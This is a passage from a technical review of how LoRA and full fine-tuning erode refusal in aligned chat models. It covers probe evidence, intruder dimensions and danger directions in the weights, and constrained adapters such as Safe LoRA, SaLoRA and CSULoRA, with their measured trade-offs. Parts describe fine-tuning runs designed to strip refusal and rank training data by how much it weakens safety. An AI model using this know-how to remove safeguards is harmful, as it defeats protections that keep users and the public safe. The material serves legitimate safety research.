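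Just before the answer, models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points retained a median of 0.38 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.87 for the others. Across all 138 models, larger rises in compliance went with less remaining separation (rank correlation −0.87). The harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had stayed in place.

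The drift varied between requests. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, a request for tools that collect email addresses scored 0.65 before LoRA training on Alpaca and 0.01 after it. Llama answered that request after the training. A request about growing resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but Llama still refused it.

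#### LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same three instruction datasets. Each row of the table gives the range over nine runs. Movement is how far a typical request's hidden state shifted, divided by the distance between the aligned model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests.

| Model and method | Separation retained, end of request | Separation retained, before answer | Movement, end of request | Movement, before answer |
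|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1.03–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.56–0.74 | 1.21–1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 | 1.02–1.50 | 1.68–1.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 1.01–1.02 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.45–0.53 | 1.05–1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.72–0.94 | 1.23–1.32 |

Both methods preserved the separation at the end of the request but reduced it before the answer. Full fine-tuning reduced it more and moved the hidden states further at both positions. The simplest interpretation is that both methods cause the same kind of change, and full fine-tuning causes more of it.

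Probes on the outputs of individual blocks support this. Just before the answer, the MLP outputs lost more separation than the attention outputs under either method. In Llama, the MLP outputs retained 0.24–0.28 after LoRA and 0.20–0.22 after full fine-tuning. The MLP outputs changed in much the same way under both methods, even though LoRA could not alter the MLP weights because its adapters were attached only to the attention matrices.

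Full fine-tuning may have caused the larger change because it trained these models harder, rather than because of the method itself. The researchers had no intermediate versions of the fully fine-tuned models, so they couldn't check whether LoRA passes through the same states more slowly.

The reading before the answer is also only a rough measure of how much a model will comply. The fully fine-tuned Llama model that complied least, with 53.5% of harmful requests, retained the least separation (0.23), while two LoRA versions that complied slightly more retained 0.27 and 0.31. Much of the strong overall correlation comes from the difference between models that lost refusal and models that kept it.

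Some of the change before the answer is unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for whether a request was long or short also lost separation there, retaining 0.58 in models with weakened refusal and 0.72 in the others. But separation on the harmfulness probe tracked refusal much more closely. Within each of the eight aligned models, every version with weakened refusal retained less harmfulness separation than every version without it.

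The result at the end of the request is also less clear on unfamiliar requests. The harmful and harmless requests behind that result came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from other collections, Llama retained a median of 91% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that position after LoRA and 81% after full fine-tuning, while Qwen retained 84% and 83%. Full fine-tuning may therefore have slightly weakened Llama's ability to recognize harm.

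A probe shows what information can be read from a hidden state, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

### The two methods change the weights differently

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with a strength σ called its singular value. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares these parts before and after training and finds a difference that the training loss and test scores don't show.

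The researchers compared each of the ten strongest output directions in a fine-tuned matrix with every output direction in the original matrix. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original direction was below a chosen threshold. Such directions can exist even though the original ones span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector that points equally along all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

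Llama-2-7B models trained with LoRA on programming or mathematics had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions, because full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. At rank 2048, LoRA on mathematics resembled full fine-tuning and produced no intruder dimensions.

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

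W' = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W is the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves W unchanged, and setting λ to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting and contribute little to the new task.

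But intruders can't explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning doesn't produce them. It must damage old abilities in some other way.

Intruders also build up. When the researchers trained the small model RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. A single LoRA run may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of merging many adapters in sequence.

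Intruders appear in an adapter only once its update reaches a certain strength, so a lightly trained adapter may have none. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts that strength to within a factor of two for 82.2% of the layers tested, and reports that forgetting begins at about the predicted strength.

### Does a difference in weights mean a difference in refusal?

Not necessarily, because very different changes to a matrix can have the same effect on a given input. The toy matrix used earlier to explain rank gave outputs of 3 for grammar, 4 for arithmetic and 3 for refusal when its input was (1, 1, 1). A rank-one update removed the refusal signal. So does this update, which has the highest possible rank:

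```
[  1  -1   0 ]   grammar
[  0   1  -1 ]   arithmetic
[ -1  -1  -1 ]   refusal
```

Both updates give 3, 4 and 0 for the input (1, 1, 1), but they differ on other inputs. For (1, 0, 0), the rank-one update changes nothing, while the other raises the grammar signal by 1 and lowers the refusal signal by 1. Similarly, two fine-tuned models could respond to harmful requests in the same way but differ in what else they have lost.

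Intruder dimensions are unlikely to be necessary for losing refusal, because full fine-tuning rarely produces them, yet it weakened refusal more than LoRA did in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. They might still be one way LoRA weakens refusal. The forgetting experiments measured general language modelling and ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether this is the case. A direct test would be to shrink the intruder dimensions in a chat model that had lost refusals after LoRA training on Alpaca, then send it the harmful requests again.

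In one experiment, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same harmful data moved a model's internal states in different directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Starting from the base model, LoRA moved the internal states slightly toward a direction associated with such misbehaviour (cosine similarity of about 0.12), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.12 to −0.18). In the chat version of the model, full fine-tuning again moved them away, while rank-one LoRA hardly moved them. Training on harmless instructions may not produce such a contrast.

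### How refusal is lost during training

Two other studies describe how the loss develops, one mainly under full fine-tuning and the other mainly under LoRA.

#### Full fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a fine-tuned model keeps its internal signs of harm but no longer turns them into a refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training and then fully fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Before and after the full fine-tuning, they estimated how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights.

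To measure sharpness, the researchers took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and computed the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. They then averaged the matrices ggᵀ and took the largest eigenvalue as the sharpness. A high value means that a small weight change in the worst direction can strongly affect refusal.

In the last layer's down projection, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold in a control experiment on science questions. When the researchers converted each layer's hidden states into scores for possible next words, the scores for refusal words still rose in the late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up higher. This fits the probe results, in which harmfulness was still detectable after the model had stopped refusing.

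Guo and colleagues also copied the hidden state after the last layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. They conclude that refusal fails in the last layer. But the model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the preference even if the damage were in earlier layers. Cao and colleagues found that, in five of eight aligned models, the two groups of models had already diverged by the middle layers.

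The study includes LoRA only to compare behaviour. The adapters had rank 32 and α = 64. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests, and accuracy on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. These models had no extra refusal training.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers: before; 100 examples; 5,000 examples | MMLU accuracy: before; 100 examples; 5,000 examples |
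|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2%; 75.4%; 71.2% | 68.6%; 55.0%; 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2%; 2.4%; 44.8% | 68.6%; 68.2%; 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3%; 63.6%; 57.9% | 74.3%; 69.7%; 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3%; 4.5%; 9.1% | 74.3%; 74.2%; 71.7% |

LoRA looks far safer here, especially after 100 examples, but it had probably learned very little by then. Five epochs at a batch size of 32 come to about 20 steps, and LoRA's learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning (2 × 10⁻⁴ versus 5 × 10⁻⁵). Thinking Machines suggests a factor of about 15 for such short runs. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced Llama's general-knowledge accuracy almost to the level of guessing, so its settings were too harsh to produce a useful model.

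Guo and colleagues think that LoRA delays the loss by limiting sharpness near the output. This is plausible, but they measured sharpness only in fully fine-tuned models, so they did not test this explanation.

The damage was easy to repair. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring unsafe answers down to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. This suggests that the model had kept some of what it needed to refuse.

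#### LoRA

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout LoRA training. They first trained copies of each aligned model on unsafe data and used the resulting change in weights as a "danger direction". Preference training on safety data gave them a safety direction. They then trained the models with rank-8 adapters on 5,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples and measured how far the weights moved along each direction.

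In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights drifted steadily toward danger and hardly moved toward safety. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, most of the drift came before most of the harm. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights drifted quickly, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Cao and colleagues saw a similar delay in their LoRA runs. After 25 of 200 steps, the separation before the answer had fallen to a median of 0.50, close to its final 0.45, but harmful compliance had risen by less than half as much as it eventually would.

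The "danger direction" may be less specific to danger than its name implies. Training on harmful requests with answers teaches a model to answer directly, and so does training on Dolly. Some of the shared drift could reflect this tendency to answer directly.

Training examples that are risky for LoRA are probably risky for full fine-tuning too, judging by the one test in which Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning. They scored each example by how much further a single LoRA update on it would push Qwen3-8B toward danger than toward safety. They then fully fine-tuned the model on five sets of 1,000 examples, ranked by score. The share of harmful answers was 10.7% for the highest-scoring set and fell with each lower-scoring set, to 7.8%, 5.3%, 3.8% and 2.6%. If the scores were unrelated to the results, this order would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

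Full fine-tuning did much less damage than LoRA here. After LoRA fine-tuning on the highest-scoring sets, models gave harmful answers to between 41% and 71% of the requests, depending on the dataset and danger direction. LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, which is the usual ratio.

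## Can an adapter be constrained so that it keeps safety?

Some constrained forms of LoRA keep much more of a model's safety than ordinary LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. In one comparison, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca, but to 3.5% when the adapter could not change certain output directions. The direction of an update therefore affects safety, and training few parameters is not enough to protect it. But the constraints work much better on some models than on others, and they can reduce task accuracy. In one independent test, ordinary LoRA did no damage that a constraint could have prevented.

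SC-LoRA, the adapter from the Samsum experiment that did best on safety, only chooses where training begins. The methods below restrict the update itself.

### Safe LoRA corrects a finished adapter

Hsu and colleagues introduced Safe LoRA in 2024. It leaves training unchanged and edits the adapter afterwards, one matrix at a time. The method assumes that the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version shows which directions matter for safety. It starts by subtracting one set of weights from the other:

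V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For Llama-2, these are the chat and base models that Meta published. The next step builds a projection from V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW = BA by Ĉ keeps only the part whose outputs lie in directions that V can produce. Safe LoRA then measures how similar the projected update is to the original:

⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, ĈΔW replaces ΔW; otherwise ΔW stays the same. The corrected update is (ĈB)A, so its rank is no higher than before.

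Computing Ĉ is slow, so Hsu and colleagues normally use a version that is about 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

This operation also rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, these factors average ‖V‖/4096. If alignment training changed a typical weight by 0.001, ‖V‖ is about 4 and the average factor is about 0.001. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the adapter's update to almost nothing in the matrices it corrects.

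The exact formula has the opposite weakness. If V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing.

#### Results on harmless data

Hsu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to Llama-2-7b-Chat after training rank-8 adapters on Alpaca or on 1,000 Samsum conversations. They measured attack success rate with their keyword judge, and task performance with MT-Bench for Alpaca and ROUGE-1 for Samsum.

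| Training data | Method | Harmfulness score | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 (MT-Bench); 34% (ROUGE-1) |
| Alpaca | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.67% | 5.06 |
| Alpaca | Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.67% | 5.62 |
| Samsum | LoRA | 1.27 | 9.70% | 49.57% |
| Samsum | Safe LoRA | 1.061 | 3.94% | 50.96% |

Safe LoRA restored nearly all of the lost safety in both cases. On Samsum it corrected only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, and the model still summarised well. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret, because training on Alpaca lowers the MT-Bench score. A correction that removed much of the training would also bring both the safety and MT-Bench scores back towards those of the original model.

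There is some evidence that Safe LoRA's correction may restore safety by removing most of the adapter's effect. When Hsu and colleagues trained a model on harmful data and then corrected every adapted matrix, its results became almost identical to the original model's, with a harmfulness score of 1.055 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34. They did not try deleting the adapter from the matrices that Safe LoRA selects, which would show whether the direction of the corrected update contributes anything.

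The same correction works without an adapter. For full fine-tuning, ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned and aligned weights, and the corrected matrix is

W_aligned + CΔW

Hsu and colleagues tested this only on harmful data, where it lowered the harmfulness score from 4.71 to 1.05. Any protection the correction gives doesn't depend on having few trainable parameters.

### SaLoRA restricts the adapter during training

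*SaLoRA* takes its directions from the model's behaviour instead of from a second set of weights. The researchers ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the aligned model and recorded each adapted matrix's outputs. The 32 strongest directions in these outputs form the columns of a matrix U. During training, the layer computes

Wx + (I − UUᵀ)(BA − B₀A₀)x

where I is the identity matrix and B₀A₀ is the adapter's starting value. The factor I − UUᵀ removes whatever the trained adapter would add along the 32 directions. It leaves the other 4,064 directions of a 4096-dimensional output free, so unlike Safe LoRA's fast version, it doesn't shrink most of the update.

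In the toy matrix from the discussion of rank, the outputs for the input (1, 1, 1) were 3 for grammar, 4 for arithmetic and 3 for refusal, and a rank-one update reduced refusal to 0. If U is the refusal direction (0, 0, 1), the constraint cancels that update completely. But SaLoRA builds U from the strongest outputs on harmful prompts, which also reflect grammar and other abilities. If U instead points along the whole output (3, 4, 3), the same update still reduces refusal to 0.79. The real method uses 32 directions, so it is more likely to cover refusal, but isn't guaranteed to.

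The researchers trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch and had Llama Guard 3 judge their answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. They also tested PiSSA and DoRA, a variant that trains extra parameters to adjust the size of the weights. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers at rank 16, then at rank 32.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
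|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7; 31.7 | 23.7; 25.3 | 31.7; 35.7 | 15.7; 14.5 | 3.5; 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7; 13.8 | 18.8; 16.7 | 17.4; 18.1 | 10.1; 9.4 | 2.9; 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7; 8.7 | 10.1; 9.4 | 13.8; 14.5 | 8.5; 6.7 | 2.9; 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5; 71.7 | 64.5; 66.7 | 83.3; 86.9 | 63.0; 66.7 | 31.7; 36.5 |

SaLoRA had the lowest rate in every comparison. At rank 32 on Llama-2-7B, LoRA, PiSSA and SaLoRA each trained 16.8 million parameters and DoRA 17.1 million, so the number of parameters can't explain the differences. Doubling the rank made ordinary LoRA less safe on one model and safer on the other three.

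These runs don't show how much each model learned from Alpaca. A second experiment, on 15,000 commonsense questions, measured both task accuracy and safety. With rank-64 adapters, Llama-2-7b-Chat learned the task about equally well using PiSSA (65.9% average accuracy) and SaLoRA (65.7%), but its rate of harmful answers was 10.1% with PiSSA and 0.7% with SaLoRA.

The test somewhat favours SaLoRA because the test requests came from the same collection as the prompts that defined U, though none of those prompts were reused. The constraint also makes learning harder. SaLoRA uses examples of the new task to choose its starting values, and without this step it did worse than ordinary LoRA on the commonsense questions.

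### Blocking harmful inputs instead of outputs

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) restrict which inputs the adapter responds to. They record the vectors X that enter each weight matrix when the model reads harmful prompts, then build a projection P onto the null space of X, the input directions that these prompts don't use. The adapter's update BA becomes BAP. Because PX is zero, training the adapter can't change the matrix's output for the recorded vectors.

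In the toy example, the harmful input is (1, 1, 1) and A is (0, −1, −2). The projection changes A to (1, 0, −1), which gives zero for the harmful input, so the outputs for that input stay at 3, 4 and 3. The adapter can still change the response to other inputs.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful prompts. After training on GSM8K without harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 8.8% with LoRA and 2.8% with the constrained adapter. The constrained model also solved slightly more problems (26.0% against 24.6%).

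Their clearest test of direction used training data with 10% harmful examples. It compared two adapters of the same size, with starting values chosen the same way, but only one had the projection. The adapter with the projection gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time, against 52.0% for the one without it, and task accuracy was nearly the same (28.0% against 28.6%). This is good evidence that direction can matter even when adapters are the same size and learn the task about equally well, though the difference might be smaller with harmless training data.

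### What Safe LoRA costs in accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA independently on four models and four harmless datasets with checkable answers. They compared the most accurate LoRA version of each model with two Safe LoRA versions, the most accurate and the least harmful. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers.

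| Data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.9; 5.1 | 68.5; 6.9 | 67.8; 3.2 | 49.7; 2.5 |
| Science10k | 48.1; 5.1 | 74.1; 3.6 | 69.9; 6.7 | 67.7; 3.3 |
| ARC | 76.4; 5.1 | 85.6; 6.5 | 85.6; 5.2 | 82.8; 1.8 |
| BoolQ | 72.0; 5.1 | 90.8; 7.8 | 90.7; 10.0 | 90.4; 7.1 |

On GSM8K, the most accurate Safe LoRA version halved the harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The least harmful version lost nearly 19 of the 22.5 points of accuracy gained from training. On Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than LoRA.

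The most accurate Safe LoRA version was less harmful than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and more harmful in the other five. Some of the largest improvements were on ARC, where the judge often mislabels single-letter answers. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA made Qwen3-4B safer and raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1%. On Science10k, however, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7%.

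A developer would therefore have to test several Safe LoRA versions for both accuracy and safety. Ordinary LoRA had done little harm to most of these models, so Safe LoRA often had little to repair. The comparison didn't include Alpaca, on which Safe LoRA had its most impressive result.

### When ordinary LoRA makes a model refuse more

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SaLoRA on Alpaca in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They trained two small chat models on 5,000 examples for one epoch, then sent each model 100 harmful requests.

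| Model | Refusals before | After LoRA | After SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Ordinary LoRA did not weaken refusal in either model, and Llama refused 13 more requests than before. This contradicts the usual finding that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusal. Cao and colleagues, for example, saw a large loss of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

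The result can't show that SaLoRA prevents a loss of safety, because no loss occurred. SaLoRA's lead over LoRA on Llama is only four requests, too few to mean much. The rise from 82% to 99% also shows that SaLoRA didn't keep the model's behaviour on harmful requests fixed, although the change happened to make it safer. In the researchers' own test, SaLoRA at rank 16 also made Mistral safer, lowering its rate of harmful answers from 47.8% to 31.7%.

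Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safety of these small models. The same survey describes a full fine-tuning run, designed to weaken refusal using only harmless examples, that reduced refusals from 74% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 22% in Qwen. A single LoRA run that causes no damage therefore doesn't show that LoRA is safe.

Other researchers have also had difficulty testing constrained adapters on harmless data. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama-3 results for Alpaca because the attack success rate rose by only about three points at a suitable learning rate. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the loss of safety from harmless data too inconsistent to use as a test, so they added 5% unsafe examples. Much of the evidence for constrained adapters therefore comes from data containing harmful examples, and the results may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

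### Are there separate directions for safety?

Safe LoRA assumes that V, the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, mainly encodes safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They trained the models on either mathematics or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay along V's strongest directions. As a control, they kept the part along random directions.

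V's strongest directions preserved more of the improvement in mathematics than random directions did, but they also preserved more of the harmfulness. In another test, the researchers trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed V's strongest directions. Harmfulness fell about as quickly as when they removed random directions, but accuracy in mathematics fell faster.

V therefore seems to show where any training has a strong effect, whether good or bad. This fits the accuracy losses that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. The problem is smaller for SaLoRA and the null-space method, which don't use V. But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and ordinary prompts activate overlapping directions in the models, so constraints based on harmful prompts may block some useful learning. A constraint can still protect refusal without isolating it, as long as the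 model can learn the new task using the remaining directions.

CSULoRA tries to reduce the cost by shrinking suspect parts of the update instead of deleting them. It divides the update into four parts, according to whether their inputs and outputs lie in V's main directions. The part that lies in them on both sides stays unchanged, and each of the others shrinks by a factor of

1/(1 + λ)

where λ is larger for parts that make up more of the update. In the test with 5% unsafe examples, this worked well on both models, while the older methods were unreliable. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that the models answered without a recognised refusal phrase.

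| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.5 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 1.4 |

Safe LoRA nearly restored Gemma's safety but failed on Llama. SaLoRA helped Llama somewhat and did nothing for Gemma. CSULoRA can shrink part of the update to about a twentieth of its size, so its success may again come partly from a smaller update. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the directions they take from V as only a proxy for safety.

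### What a developer needs

| Method | When it acts | What it needs besides the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | After training | The unaligned model's weights and a threshold |
| CSULoRA | After training | The unaligned model's weights |
| SaLoRA | During training | About 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, and examples of the new task |
| Null-space method | During training | Several hundred harmful prompts |

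In their usual form, Safe LoRA and CSULoRA need a model's base version, but some developers publish only the aligned version. Hsu and colleagues showed that an aligned model whose safety has been removed by further training can replace the missing base model, with very similar results. However, anyone using this substitute would have to create and store an unsafe model.

SaLoRA and the null-space method avoid this problem, but they can't repair an adapter already trained without them. They also need enough suitable prompts. When Zhang and colleagues built their projection from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4–6% when they used more than 220. SaLoRA's saved adapters take up twice as much space as ordinary ones because they must include the starting values.

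All four methods require direct access to the model's weights. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's online service usually don't have that access, so they can't add such a constraint themselves.
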